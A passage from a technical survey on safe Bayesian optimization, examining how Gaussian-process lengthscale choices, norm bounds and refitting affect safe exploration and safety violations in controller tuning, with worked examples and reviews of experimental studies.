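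A version of β that Fiedler and colleagues recommend, because a computer can evaluate it directly, shows the size of the effect. It replaces the maximum information gain with the gain from the inputs the algorithm has actually tried. With 30 evenly spaced measurements on the unit interval, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, B = 2 and δ = 0.01, the information gain is about 18 for a lengthscale of 0.2 and about 47 for 0.05, which gives β = 8.8 and β = 12.2. Doubling B for the shorter lengthscale raises its β to 14.2. For β this large, the certified radius around a noise-free reading of 1 is close to ℓ/β. Making the lengthscale four times shorter and doubling B therefore reduces the radius from 0.023 to 0.0035, a factor of more than six.

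Fiedler and colleagues measured how a large β affects exploration by running SafeOpt with the correct lengthscale on 100 functions of norm 10, with 10,000 runs of 20 trials on each. When they gave the algorithm the true norm, 30.4 per cent of runs never got started. This rose to 68.3 per cent with a norm bound of 20, and was 1.9 per cent with the rule of thumb β = 2. Under Ziomek and colleagues' rule, a lengthscale four times shorter requires doubling the norm bound. Because these runs used the correct lengthscale, their failures reflect only part of the harm a shorter one would do. In a separate test with Matérn kernels, performance suffered more when Fiedler and colleagues set the lengthscale to 0.2 times the true value than when they set it to 4 times the true value.

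### Noisy measurements stop supporting one another

When measurements are noisy, a GP averages out the noise by combining readings from nearby inputs, and the lengthscale determines how near those inputs have to be.

If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and β is again 2, a single reading of 1 gives a lower bound of −0.09 at the measured input, so the algorithm can't certify even that input. With five readings of 1 at inputs 0.05 apart, a lengthscale of 0.2 gives a lower bound of 0.51 at the middle input, almost as high as if all five readings had been taken there. A lengthscale of 0.05 gives 0.10, which is less than two readings at the middle input would give, so the algorithm has to repeat trials to make up the difference.

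A larger β makes this worse. In the earlier example with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, an isolated reading of 1 gives a lower bound of 0.12 when β = 8.8 and −0.22 when β = 12.2. At the shorter lengthscale, the algorithm would have to measure the same input again before it could certify that input from measurements there alone.

The repeated trials tend to cluster at the edge of the certified safe set. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) describes how a rule that only explores keeps sampling near the edge until the set can't grow any further. The rule then reduces the uncertainty at the edge to very low values before sampling the interior.

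### When a short lengthscale is actually safe

Shortening the lengthscale can raise the function's norm. For the example function from the previous section, the norm rises from 1.74 at the true lengthscale of 0.2 to 2.38 at 0.05, so the guarantee for β = 2 no longer holds, even with noise-free data. Ziomek and colleagues' scaling doubles the norm bound for this change in lengthscale, so any valid bound at 0.2 becomes at least 3.47, which is large enough. A user who shortens the lengthscale without changing B makes the model more cautious in practice but can no longer rely on the proof.

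In this example, losing the proof does little harm near the first measurement, because setting β = 2 and ℓ = 0.05 amounts to assuming a slope of at most about 40, and the function's steepest slope is below 8.5. With a squared exponential or Matérn kernel, no lengthscale makes the guarantee apply to a safety function with a sudden jump, such as one that collapses as soon as a machine becomes unstable, because every function in the kernel's RKHS is continuous. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* lists discontinuities among the things existing methods usually struggle with.

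Setting β to a constant by rule of thumb removes the safety guarantee at any lengthscale. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that a constant β roughly limits the probability of failure in each iteration, not over the whole run. If each trial had an independent 1 per cent chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one violation would be 10 per cent over 11 trials and 34 per cent over 42. A short lengthscale leads to shorter steps, which should lower the risk of each trial, but the larger number of trials offsets some of that benefit.

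The lengthscale also has to be short enough along every axis, and shortening it does not help if the prior mean is too high.

### What a stall costs

Trials take a lot of time or money in most settings where people use these methods. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* describes antenna tuning in which evaluating one setting can take up to a day, because operators measure performance from daily totals. At one trial a day, the rough trial count for the flat function comes to a week and a half with a lengthscale of 0.2 and six weeks with 0.05.

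A run that stalls also ends with a worse setting, since it can only recommend inputs from the region it has certified as safe. Fiedler and colleagues scored each run by how far the function value at its recommended input exceeded the threshold, as a share of the largest possible excess. The average final score was 82 per cent with the true norm bound and 77 per cent with twice that bound. Setting β = 2 raised the average to 89 per cent, but with safety violations.

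The risk that I would worry about most is what the user does next.

A user whose run stalls may be tempted to lengthen the lengthscale or lower β until exploration resumes, but the intervals may not hold at the value where it does. The user can't check this from the data, which all come from a small region where the function may look flat. Fiedler and colleagues stress that a hard safety requirement rules out such a tuning phase, since the constraint applies from the first trial.

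Sometimes no single lengthscale works well across the whole domain. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) point out in *PACSBO* that a function can be much rougher in its unsafe regions, for example where the system becomes unstable, than in the safe region where the algorithm takes its measurements. A norm bound that covers the whole domain is then needlessly cautious in the safe region. Similarly, a lengthscale short enough to fit a drop at the edge of the safe region is too short for the flatter part inside it, and makes the algorithm needlessly cautious there.

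### Telling a stall from the true boundary

An algorithm also stops expanding when it reaches the real edge of the safe region. The list of possible expanders is empty in both cases, so a stopping rule that waits until no new safe inputs can be found does not distinguish them.

The user can tell a stall from a true safety boundary by the readings at the edge of the certified safe set. At a true boundary the readings are close to the safety threshold, while in a stall they are well above it and only the width of the confidence interval keeps the algorithm from expanding the set. With several safety constraints, the user has to check the readings for the one that blocks expansion.

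Recomputing the certified safe set with a longer lengthscale shows whether the lengthscale stopped the run, and it requires no new trials. In the grid example, where the single measured value is 1, increasing the lengthscale from 0.02 to 0.2 expands the certified radius from 0.0094 to 0.094. In the example function, the value measured at 0.14, near the crossing, is 0.07. Using that measurement alone, increasing the lengthscale from 0.05 to 0.2 moves the edge of the certified set only from 0.142 to 0.147, short of the crossing at 0.149. A large change means that the lengthscale stopped the run, but it is not evidence that the newly certified inputs are safe.

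Exploration can also appear to stall for two other reasons. First, the algorithm may no longer be trying to expand the safe set. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* describes a selection rule that stops expanding the set once the optimum no longer seems likely to lie near its border, even if the set could still grow. Second, the remaining safe inputs may lie beyond an unsafe gap that SafeOpt cannot cross. *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer* (Li, Duennbier and colleagues, 2024) shows that methods based on a standard GP share this limit, because their confidence is centred on the observed data. In that case, experts have to supply safe starting data from each region, or the model needs data from a related task.

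## Choosing a lengthscale before and during exploration

The first trial depends on the lengthscale, so an engineer has to choose a value before there are any measurements. The value can come from expert knowledge or data on similar systems. Once measurements arrive, the engineer can keep the initial value or re-estimate it from them.

### Fixing the lengthscale from expert knowledge

Stenger and colleagues list eight studies of safe Bayesian optimization that fixed the hyperparameters in advance. The most common choice is a Matérn 3/2 kernel with short lengthscales. They add that it is not always clear how to find such values for a truly unknown function.

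Berkenkamp and colleagues explain why they did not re-estimate the hyperparameters during their quadrotor experiments. Engineers who model a machine's dynamics with a GP usually fit the hyperparameters to data they already have. In Bayesian optimization, the model determines where measurements are taken, so an error in the hyperparameters affects the data needed to correct it. The fitted confidence intervals may then fail to contain the true function, and safety depends on those intervals. They therefore treated the kernel as a statement of prior knowledge and accepted that vaguer prior knowledge requires more trials.

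Engineers rarely think in lengthscales, but they often have an idea of how steeply a safety function can fall. A slope check connects the two, using the limit of B/ℓ that the norm bound puts on the slope under a squared exponential kernel. The limit rests on an inequality that Fiedler (2023), in *Lipschitz and Hölder continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, describes as folklore. The difference f(x) − f(x′) is the inner product of f with k(·, x) − k(·, x′), so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it is at most the norm of f times the norm of that kernel difference. The second norm is the square root of 2(1 − exp(−r²/2ℓ²)), which is at most r/ℓ because 1 − exp(−u) is never larger than u. If the true function could have a slope of L, the lengthscale must therefore satisfy

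ℓ ≤ B/L.

In the example function, L is about 8.5 and B = 2, so ℓ must be at most 0.24. With several inputs, the check applies to each axis separately. For the Matérn 3/2 kernel, the steepest slope is √3·B/ℓ. A prior standard deviation of κ multiplies the limit for either kernel by κ.

The two quadrotor experiments show why the check should include κ. Both used a lengthscale of 0.05. Berkenkamp and colleagues set κ to 5 per cent of the initial controller's performance for the linear controller, and to 20 per cent for the nonlinear one because they hoped for an improvement of about that size. Relative to the initial performance, the nonlinear controller's model therefore allowed slopes four times as steep.

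Passing the check is necessary but not sufficient for the norm to be at most B. The check is almost exact for the example function, whose norm reaches 2 at a lengthscale of 0.234, because a positive bump next to a negative one is close to the steepest shape its norm permits. For a single bump of height 1, exp(−x²/2s²) with s = 0.1, the check allows lengthscales that are much too long. The bump's steepest slope is 6.1, so with B = 2 the check allows lengthscales up to 0.33. But the norm exceeds 2 just above 0.140 and is infinite from 0.141 onwards.

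Suppose the model uses a lengthscale of 0.33 and has noise-free measurements of this bump at −0.1 and 0, where the values are 0.61 and 1. It extends the rise between these points past the peak and predicts 1.27 at 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.12. The true value there is 0.61, which is 5.5 standard deviations lower. A limit on the slope does not restrict how quickly the slope can change, but the same reasoning applies to the second derivative, which cannot exceed √3B/ℓ² for the squared exponential kernel. The bump's curvature at its peak is 100, so the largest lengthscale allowed falls from 0.33 to 0.19, which is still too long.

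The check also needs a value for B, and it constrains only the ratio of B to ℓ. Doubling both leaves the slope limit unchanged, so the example function passes with B = 4 and a lengthscale of 0.47, even though it has no finite norm at that lengthscale. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) argue that established engineering knowledge cannot currently give a reliable bound on the norm. They prefer to base safety on a known slope bound alone.

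A slope bound is easier to discuss with an engineer, but it also has to be estimated. Stenger and colleagues suggest using a sensitivity analysis or a simulation. A sensitivity analysis on the real system can only vary the inputs near a safe starting point, and the steepest drop may lie elsewhere. A simulation can cross into the unsafe region without causing damage, but it is only useful if it reproduces the failure the engineer is worried about.

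### Learning the lengthscale from earlier tasks

If a company has already tuned similar machines, it can choose the lengthscale that would have given reliable confidence intervals on those machines. *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues, 2022) introduces a method for choosing the lengthscale and prior variance together in this way.

They score each pair of values by replaying the old experiments. For every task and every t, they give the GP the first t measurements and let it predict the rest. They then compute two quantities:

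- Calibration measures whether the intervals are wide enough. At each of 20 confidence levels between 80 and 100 per cent, at least that share of the later measurements should fall inside the interval.
- Sharpness measures whether the intervals are narrow enough to be useful. It is the average predicted standard deviation at the later measurements, and smaller is better.

Wide intervals are easy to calibrate but allow little exploration. Rothfuss and colleagues therefore look for the pair with the narrowest intervals among those that pass the calibration test at every level, on every task and after every number of measurements. A single failure anywhere in the old data excludes a pair.

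Scoring a pair is slow because, with 20 old tasks of 400 measurements each, it takes almost 8,000 rounds of GP prediction. A longer lengthscale or a smaller variance makes the intervals narrower, so the search can rule out some pairs without scoring them. If a pair fails the calibration test, the search also discards all pairs with a longer lengthscale and a smaller variance. If a pair passes, it discards those with a shorter lengthscale and a larger variance, because they can only be less sharp. In the robot problem described below, the search had come very close to the best pair after 20 evaluations. Calibration does not always worsen as the lengthscale grows, but Rothfuss and colleagues found that it does in almost all cases if the prior variance is at least the variance of the measured values.

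The robot was a high-precision linear axis for inspecting semiconductor wafers. The task was to tune three controller gains to reduce the position error, while keeping the highest vibration frequency under a limit to protect the machine. The old tasks were movements ranging from 10 micrometres to 10 millimetres. Rothfuss and colleagues simulated the robot so that they could also try hyperparameters that might be unsafe. They ran a safe optimizer for 200 iterations with each pair of lengthscale and variance on a grid, and every pair that passed the calibration test gave a run without violations.

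They then used the old data to train neural networks for the GP's mean and kernel. In regions without enough data, the training pulls this learned model towards an ordinary GP with the chosen lengthscale and variance. On the robot and two synthetic problems, the method using this model found good settings much faster than SafeOpt and a related algorithm, GoOSE, which both used only the chosen lengthscale and variance. None of the methods violated a constraint.

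These results support the approach, but the number of runs was modest. The experiments tested each method on at least four new tasks, with five random seeds per task. If 20 runs were independent, zero violations would still be compatible with a violation rate of up to 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Rothfuss and colleagues warn that the method may fail to ensure safety if there are too few old data or if the new task differs systematically from the old ones.

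The old data came from SafeOpt runs with conservative hyperparameters and contained only safe measurements, which is realistic for a careful company but leaves out the most important cases. The replay tests predictions beyond the first measurements, but only where the outcome was safe. A sharp drop just outside the region that the earlier runs explored would not appear in the data. Somebody also had to choose the conservative values for those runs, so the method doesn't help choose them for the first machine of its kind.

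### Refitting the lengthscale during the run

Without earlier tasks, the only data are those from the run itself. The standard way to fit a lengthscale to them is to maximize the marginal likelihood, the probability density that the model assigned to the measured values before seeing them. For t measurements y and prior mean zero, its logarithm is

ln p(y) = −½ yᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y − ½ ln det(K + λI) − (t/2) ln 2π.

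The first term measures how well the values fit the kernel's correlations. The second is larger for models that concentrate their probability on few possible data sets, and it grows with the lengthscale because a longer lengthscale makes the values more strongly correlated.

An example with two noise-free readings shows the danger of choosing the lengthscale by maximum likelihood. If the prior variance is 1 and the readings are nearly equal and close to 1, the most likely lengthscale is roughly the distance between the inputs divided by the difference between the readings. This amounts to treating the slope between the two points as typical of the whole function. If the readings are equal, the estimate is infinite. Karvonen and Oates (2022), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Gaussian Process Regression is Ill-Posed*, proved this for Matérn-type kernels and two or more noise-free readings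 that all differ from the prior mean by the same constant. The fitted model then predicts the same difference from the prior mean everywhere, with no uncertainty. Estimating the prior mean or variance as well does not prevent this, and one form of cross-validation fails in the same way.

In the example function, refitting the lengthscale after a single safe trial can make a run dangerous even if it started with the correct lengthscale. The measurement f(0) = 1 certifies all inputs between −0.094 and 0.094 as safe. The model is equally uncertain about the two edges, so the choice of which to try first is arbitrary. If the algorithm tries the left edge, it measures 1.12. This is close to the first reading, so the refitted lengthscale is 0.81, four times too long. With β = 2, the certified safe set then extends to 0.42 on the right, although the function becomes unsafe at 0.149. If the algorithm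 had tried the right edge instead, it would have measured 0.45, and the refitted lengthscale would have been 0.16, slightly too short.

Engineers can restrain the fit by placing a prior over lengthscales and choosing the value with the highest posterior probability (maximum a posteriori, or MAP, estimation). Losalka and Scarlett (2023), in *Benefits of Monotonicity in Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, refitted the lengthscales in their safe-exploration experiments under a log-normal prior. In the example, such a prior could be centred on the true lengthscale of 0.2, with a standard deviation of 1 for the logarithm. After the same two measurements on the left, the most probable log-lengthscale would then correspond to a lengthscale of 0.41. This is closer to the true value than 0.81, but the algorithm would still certify inputs up to 0.24.

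Assuming noise in the readings also keeps the lengthscale estimate finite, since nearly equal readings could then be a coincidence. However, Karvonen and Oates found numerically that if the assumed noise is large enough, the estimate can be infinite even for readings that are not constant, because any variation in the data can then be attributed to measurement error.

### Why more data from the safe region do not correct the estimate

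Common kernels, including the squared exponential and the Matérn, are stationary, meaning that the correlation between two values depends only on how far apart the inputs are. Functions drawn from a GP with such a kernel vary at a similar rate everywhere. If the true function does too, a lengthscale estimated in one small region can reasonably be applied to the whole domain. But the safe exploration guarantee covers every function within the norm bound, and many of these vary slowly in one place and sharply in another.

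Berkenkamp and colleagues demonstrated the consequence in 2019 using their function that is almost straight except for one bump. The function has a norm of 2 under a squared exponential kernel with a lengthscale of 0.1, so it satisfies the usual assumptions. They gave the lengthscale a prior that strongly favoured short values, collected data with GP-UCB, and sampled lengthscales from the posterior. Most of the measurements lay on the straight part. Over ten random starts, the sampled lengthscales were consistently about twice as long as they should have been, the intervals missed the bump, and the optimizer got stuck at a local optimum.

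Their model averaged its predictions over the sampled lengthscales instead of relying on one estimate, which should in principle widen the intervals when the lengthscale is uncertain. But averaging helps only if short lengthscales keep a substantial share of the probability, and data from a calm region quickly reduce that share. For example, the likelihood of five noise-free readings of exactly 1, spaced 0.1 apart, is more than 400 times higher under a lengthscale of 0.4 than under one of 0.2. Even if the prior favoured 0.2 by ten to one, 0.2 would keep only about 2 per cent of the weight, and the averaged interval would be almost the same as the interval for 0.4. A more accurate sampler would still favour the wrong lengthscales, so Berkenkamp and colleagues blame the stationary model rather than the method of inference.

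No estimation method could solve the problem for a Matérn kernel. Losalka and Scarlett describe a function that is zero, which counts as safe, throughout a large initial region. The Matérn space contains bumps that are exactly zero outside a limited area, so the function could have any mixture of safe and unsafe bumps beyond the initial region, and measurements inside that region would be identical in every case.

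The squared exponential space contains no such bumps, and Losalka and Scarlett regard it as an intermediate case. In practice the difference may be slight. A dip of depth 2 with a lengthscale of 0.1, centred 0.5 away from the nearest measurement, changes that measurement by less than 0.00001, which ordinary measurement noise would hide.

Overconfidence can appear even when the data cover the whole domain. *Can we trust Bayesian uncertainty quantification from Gaussian process priors* (Hadji and Szábo, 2019) studied a slightly modified squared exponential kernel, assuming noisy observations of the entire function. Choosing the kernel's scale by maximum marginal likelihood gave overconfident intervals for a large and representative class of functions. Widening the intervals by a logarithmic factor, or adding a logarithmic term to the estimator, fixed this, but only under further restrictions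 on the function. An algorithm that samples only a safe region where the function varies little adds a second source of error.

### When refitting works

Many people who use Bayesian optimization would still advise refitting, with good reason for ordinary optimization. Berkenkamp and colleagues write that maximum likelihood estimates are often good enough when the function resembles a sample from a GP. They also found that fitting drastically improves performance in practice, because the relative lengthscales of different inputs are hard to guess. When they tuned four training settings of an image classifier, MAP estimation showed that two of them, batch size and dropout rate, hardly mattered. Refitting also helped in a study of deep brain stimulation.

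Stenger and colleagues recommend starting with MAP estimation for ordinary controller tuning. They note that maximum likelihood can be poor early in a run, when there are few measurements, and that priors favouring longer lengthscales have done very well in tests, even with many inputs. This advice does not carry over to safe exploration, where a lengthscale that is too long can lead to unsafe experiments as well as a missed optimum.

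Refitting does not always improve performance. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) compares runs with and without it in simulations with one to three parameters, using 100 runs per experiment. The tested algorithm's safety guarantee relies on geometric assumptions about the function, so refitting could not affect it. Refitting made the final result more variable, and also made it worse when the algorithm waited for each experiment to finish before choosing the next.

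Safety depends mainly on whether the function resembles a GP sample near the edge of the safe region. This is often doubtful because, as Tokmak and colleagues point out, the function can be much rougher where the system becomes unstable.

A compromise is to fit the lengthscale to the data but cap it at a fixed ceiling. For ordinary optimization, Berkenkamp and colleagues propose a similar rule that uses, for each axis, the smaller of the MAP estimate and a ceiling that falls over time. In the example function, a ceiling from the slope check would have replaced the refitted value of 0.81 with 0.235, almost exactly the longest lengthscale for which B = 2 is valid. When the fitted value is below the ceiling, the norm bound has to rise to match, since shortening the lengthscale from 0.2 to 0.16 in one dimension, for instance, can increase the norm by up to 12 per cent.

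The ceiling wastes trials when an input has little effect. The fit would correctly give that input a very long lengthscale, but the ceiling makes the algorithm explore it anyway, and in a safe run those trials are also short steps. The ceiling also depends on accurate values of L and B, and measurements in the safe region cannot confirm either.

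## What tests show about lengthscale errors and safety violations

Experiments confirm that a lengthscale that is too long can cause safety violations, but few isolate its effect. That requires running the same algorithm on the same functions, changing only the lengthscale, and counting the unsafe trials. This is practical mainly in simulation, where researchers know the true function and unsafe trials do no damage. Two such tests used lengthscales three and four times too long, and both found far more violations than the theory allows. Most of the other evidence comes from experiments that changed several settings together or did not report violations.

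### Violations with the correct lengthscale

Safety violations can have causes other than a wrong lengthscale, so a test of the lengthscale needs a baseline. Fiedler and colleagues provide one that uses the correct lengthscale. The worst of their 100 test functions produced the 2,862 failures in 10,000 runs mentioned earlier. The Lipschitz constant was also valid, at 10 per cent above the function's steepest slope, so only the confidence multiplier, β = 2, was wrong. They then computed β from a rigorous formula and varied the norm bound B.

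| Setting | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Average final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| B = 2.5 | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| B = 10 (the true norm) | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| B = 20 | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |

The tests of the rigorous formula used δ = 0.01, so a valid norm bound should keep failures to at most 1 per cent of runs. With B = 2.5, the average failure rate over all functions is within this limit. But the guarantee is supposed to hold for each function separately, and on the worst one 1,338 of 10,000 runs failed. A user has only one function and can't know whether it is one that exceeds the limit.

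The averages also show why a successful demonstration is weak evidence. With β = 2, about 96 per cent of runs had no violation. Researchers usually make only a few runs on a real machine, and these would probably all be safe even with settings that invalidate the guarantee. Fiedler and colleagues conclude from their tests, and from successful applications reported by others, that these algorithms are cautious in practice but do not ensure that hard safety constraints are met.

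Violations can occur even with a kernel that has no lengthscale. In *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023) used SafeOpt to recommend 100 films to each of ten users, and counted a film as unsafe if the user had rated it below 4 out of 5. Their linear kernel measured the similarity of two films by the inner product of their feature vectors. They did not know the true norm and set B = 3, a value from earlier work. SafeOpt recommended some unsafe films, which they attribute to a mismatch between its assumptions and the true ratings.

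### When only the lengthscale is wrong

Zhang and colleagues also tested the lengthscale directly. They built a one-dimensional safety function from squared exponential bumps with a lengthscale of 0.9 and ran a version of SafeOpt that does not use a Lipschitz constant. The GP used either the correct lengthscale or 2.7, which is three times as long. The paper gives kernel bandwidths, which convert to these lengthscales. Measurements of the safety function were noise-free.

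With the correct lengthscale and a norm bound B no smaller than the true norm of 1.69, SafeOpt tried no unsafe inputs. With the longer lengthscale and B = 1.69, the cumulative share of unsafe trials was above 30 per cent for much of the 50-trial run. It was still above 30 per cent after 25 trials, an average of more than seven unsafe trials per run by that point. The share later fell below 30 per cent, probably because the unsafe measurements had corrected the model, but on a real machine the first unsafe trial might already have caused damage.

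Changing the norm bound did not solve the problem. In runs of 20 trials with the longer lengthscale, more than 10 per cent of trials were unsafe across the range of bounds that Zhang and colleagues tried. This agrees with the theory. The safety function has no finite norm under a squared exponential kernel with a lengthscale three times too long, so no norm bound could have been valid.

In another test, Zhang and colleagues added measurement noise and set B to ten times the true norm. The formula for the certified radius then limits the first step from the starting input to about 0.15, even with negligible noise. SafeOpt's chance of a violation during the run still exceeded the permitted 10 per cent, except when the noise variance was 0.1 or more.

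In the safe runs at that noise level, the algorithm probably could not explore. The true safety value at the starting input was 0.946. With B = 16.9 and a noise variance of 0.1, SafeOpt would need about 32 readings at that input before its lower bound rose above the threshold of 0, and each run had only 25 trials. A large enough norm bound can therefore prevent violations even when the lengthscale is badly wrong, but only by keeping the algorithm from exploring.

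These averages cover 1,000 experiments without noise and 10,000 with noise, but every experiment used the same safety function. The experiments differed in the function to be maximized and in the noise. The GP for the function to be maximized also had the wrong lengthscale, and this affects which certified inputs the algorithm tries. The test therefore shows that a lengthscale error can cause many violations, but not how common this is among safety functions.

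Fiedler and colleagues tested more functions, drawn from the RKHS of a Matérn kernel. They gave the GP a lengthscale four times too long but kept SafeOpt's Lipschitz constant correct and used the rigorous β with the true norm. They report violations in 12.57 per cent of all runs, and in 943 of 10,000 runs on the worst function. These figures are inconsistent, because the average over all functions cannot be higher than the rate for the worst one. Either way, at least one function had a failure rate above 9 per cent, while a valid confidence interval would have allowed 1 per cent.

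Fiedler and colleagues changed only the lengthscale, but this also made their norm bound wrong. For a Matérn 3/2 kernel, which they used in their other Matérn tests, making the lengthscale four times as long can increase a function's norm by a factor of up to 8. The bound of 10 was correct for the true lengthscale, but it would have to be 80 to be certain to hold for the longer one. That bound would restore the guarantee but severely limit exploration, given that more than two thirds of the runs with the squared exponential kernel never started exploring when the bound was only 20.

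The violation rates in the two studies are not directly comparable, because Fiedler and colleagues counted runs with at least one violation, while the 30 per cent that Zhang and colleagues found is a share of trials. The milder result came from the setup with two forms of protection, a Matérn kernel and a correct Lipschitz constant, as the theory would predict. But the studies differ in too many ways to show how much each protection contributed.

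Fiedler and colleagues also tested a GP with the correct lengthscale but the wrong kernel family. The functions came from a Matérn 3/2 kernel, and the GP used a squared exponential one. Performance hardly changed, and they suspect that the correct lengthscale mattered more than the wrong kernel. They report no violation count, so the test does not show that the choice of kernel is unimportant for safety.

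### Antenna tuning: progress without a violation count

The antenna study, *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization*, compares two lengthscales on a more realistic problem. Researchers at the telecommunications company Ericsson simulated 15 mobile networks and tuned an antenna's tilt and horizontal beamwidth, subject to a limit on how many users could lose an acceptable signal. They ran each algorithm for 60 trials from each of 10 safe starting points per network. The main experiments used a squared exponential kernel with a lengthscale of 1, which the paper describes as a standard choice, and additional experiments used a lengthscale of 4.

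The longer lengthscale fitted the tilt functions better because they are smooth, but it performed slightly worse for beamwidth, where the functions vary much more. The researchers did not report how many violations occurred with either lengthscale, so they inferred their warning that the longer one is riskier from how a GP works, not from an experimental result. They could have tested it, since the simulator gave them the true safety functions, and others still can because the code and simulated data are public.

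The true lengthscales are also unknown. A lengthscale of 4 may be about right for tilt but too long for beamwidth, and even 1 may be too long for beamwidth. The experiment therefore shows how performance depends on the chosen lengthscale, but not how an error of a known size affects it.

A performance score cannot replace a violation count, because overconfidence often improves the score and makes unsafe settings look better. In Zhang and colleagues' 20-trial runs, SafeOpt reached about 83 per cent of the best possible value with the correct lengthscale and a valid norm bound, and more than 87.5 per cent with the wrong lengthscale. In Fiedler and colleagues' tests, the two settings that caused violations had the highest final scores of the SafeOpt runs in the table.

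### Reports from controller tuning

Stenger and colleagues cite one study, by Wischnewski and colleagues (2019), that reports safety violations due to misspecified hyperparameters. The study used an algorithm to find the shortest lap time that a given controller could achieve in an autonomous racing car. The algorithm adjusted a scale factor on the accelerations that the car's trajectory planner was allowed to use. If the factor is too high, the planned trajectory requires more grip than the tyres have. The researchers tested the method in simulation and on a full-size car.

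Stenger and colleagues also list this study among those that used β = 2, short lengthscales and hyperparameters fixed in advance. It is unclear whether the violations occurred with these cautious choices or led the researchers to adopt them. The review does not specify how many violations there were or which hyperparameter was wrong. It could have been the prior variance or the noise variance, so the case supports caution about hyperparameters in general but isn't evidence about the lengthscale alone.

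In *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (2024), violations of the safety threshold occurred mostly while the algorithm was expanding the safe set. A lengthscale error should matter most at this stage, because the algorithm relies on predictions at the edge of what it has measured. To reduce violations, the paper recommends a more conservative lengthscale, a wider confidence interval or a stricter threshold, and warns that each usually requires more trials. The advice is plausible, but the paper presents the three as alternatives without comparing how much each would help.

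*Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* reports no violations in other simulations of controller tuning, with 100 runs per experiment, either for its own algorithm or for a version of SafeOpt whose safety depends on the kernel and hyperparameters. If the runs are independent, zero violations in 100 runs are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A setting that fails in 0.86 per cent of runs, the average for B = 2.5 in Fiedler and colleagues' tests, would produce no failures in 42 per cent of 100-run experiments.

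### Why deep brain stimulation may be more forgiving

A 2022 study, mentioned earlier, appears to contradict these findings. In its simulations of deep brain stimulation, SafeOpt was fairly robust to wrong hyperparameters, and more so when the researchers refitted them during the run. Deep brain stimulation sends electrical pulses through an implant in the brain, and the safety limit protects the patient from side effects.

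The contrast could come from the shape of the safety function. Suppose side effects grow steadily with the stimulation, so that the safety function falls linearly from 1 at the starting input to 0 at a distance of 0.5. With a squared exponential kernel, β = 2 and a lengthscale of 1, a noise-free reading at the start certifies inputs up to 0.472 away, just inside the limit. The same settings failed badly on the earlier example function, which becomes unsafe at 0.149.

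Refitting also works better on such a function. If the algorithm next measures the safer edge of its certified set, it gets 1.94, and the most likely lengthscale falls from the assumed 1 to about 0.51. If it measures the other edge, it gets 0.06, and the estimate falls to about 0.35. Either result makes the model more cautious, because the function is as steep in the safe region as at the limit. Refitting was dangerous in the earlier example because the function was nearly flat on the safe side and steep at the limit.

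The direction of the errors also matters, because a test that includes some lengthscales that are too short will produce fewer violations than one that only makes the lengthscale too long. A method can therefore be robust in one medical simulation and still violate safety constraints often elsewhere. It would be risky to rely on that robustness for a machine that becomes unstable abruptly.

### What the experiments have not measured

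The two direct tests used lengthscales three and four times the true value. An engineer with some knowledge of the system might be wrong by only 20 or 50 per cent. The earlier calculations suggest that these smaller errors can matter, but they cover only the first step after a single measurement. Measuring how the violation rate over a whole run rises with the size of the error would require tests at many lengthscales.

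Rothfuss and colleagues came closer to this when they tried a grid of settings on their simulated wafer robot, but they varied the lengthscale together with the prior variance.

Both direct tests also had only one input. Most controllers have several parameters, and the lengthscale may be right for some of them and wrong for others. With more parameters, the algorithm can reach an unsafe input in more directions, but the certified region is too large only along the axes with the wrong lengthscale. One-dimensional results therefore make it hard to predict whether violations would be more or less common with several parameters.

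Fiedler and colleagues give no violation count for their runs with a lengthscale 0.2 times the true value. One would expect few violations, even though the norm bound may not have been valid for that lengthscale.

A violation count also gives a reading slightly below the threshold the same weight as one far below it, although the first may be harmless and the second may destroy the machine. A lengthscale that is too long makes the algorithm take larger steps, so it could push readings further below the threshold as well as cause more violations. Researchers could measure this in any simulation by recording how far below the threshold each unsafe trial fell.

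## Shrinking the lengthscale over time to guarantee convergence

In ordinary optimization no trial is forbidden, so an algorithm can start with a lengthscale that is too long, make mistakes, and gradually shorten it. *No-regret Bayesian Optimisation With Unknown Hyperparameters Of Any Type* (2024) counts only two earlier algorithms with a proof that this works, one published by Wang and de Freitas in 2014 and the other, A-GP-UCB, by Berkenkamp and colleagues in 2019. Both proofs show that the average regret tends to zero, but neither limits how bad a single trial can be.

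### How an optimizer gets stuck

GP-UCB tries the input with the highest upper bound, so it never tries one whose upper bound is below a value it can get elsewhere. Suppose it has noise-free readings of 0.5 at x = 0 and x = 0.5, and a reading of 0.7 far away. With a squared exponential kernel, β = 2 and a lengthscale of 0.1, the upper bound halfway between the first two readings is 2.04, so the algorithm will try that point. With a lengthscale of 1, the upper bound there is 0.60, which is below 0.7, so the algorithm rules the point out without measuring it. If the true function has a narrow peak of height 2 there, the algorithm will miss it and keep sampling near the value of 0.7, and its regret will grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

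Fitting the model to the data does not reliably prevent this. Bull (2011), in *Convergence rates of efficient global optimization algorithms*, studied expected improvement, a popular rule that picks the input with the largest expected gain over the best value so far. He proved that for Matérn kernels there are functions of small norm on which the rule, with parameters fitted by maximum likelihood, always stays at least some fixed distance from the optimum, with probability arbitrarily close to 1. His counterexample is constant over whole intervals, and the rule fails on it because the fitted prior variance shrinks in proportion to 1/n or faster after n measurements, until the model is too confident for the rule to keep exploring. Bull fixed this with a larger variance estimate, but his proof still needs a known lengthscale short enough for the function to have a finite norm.

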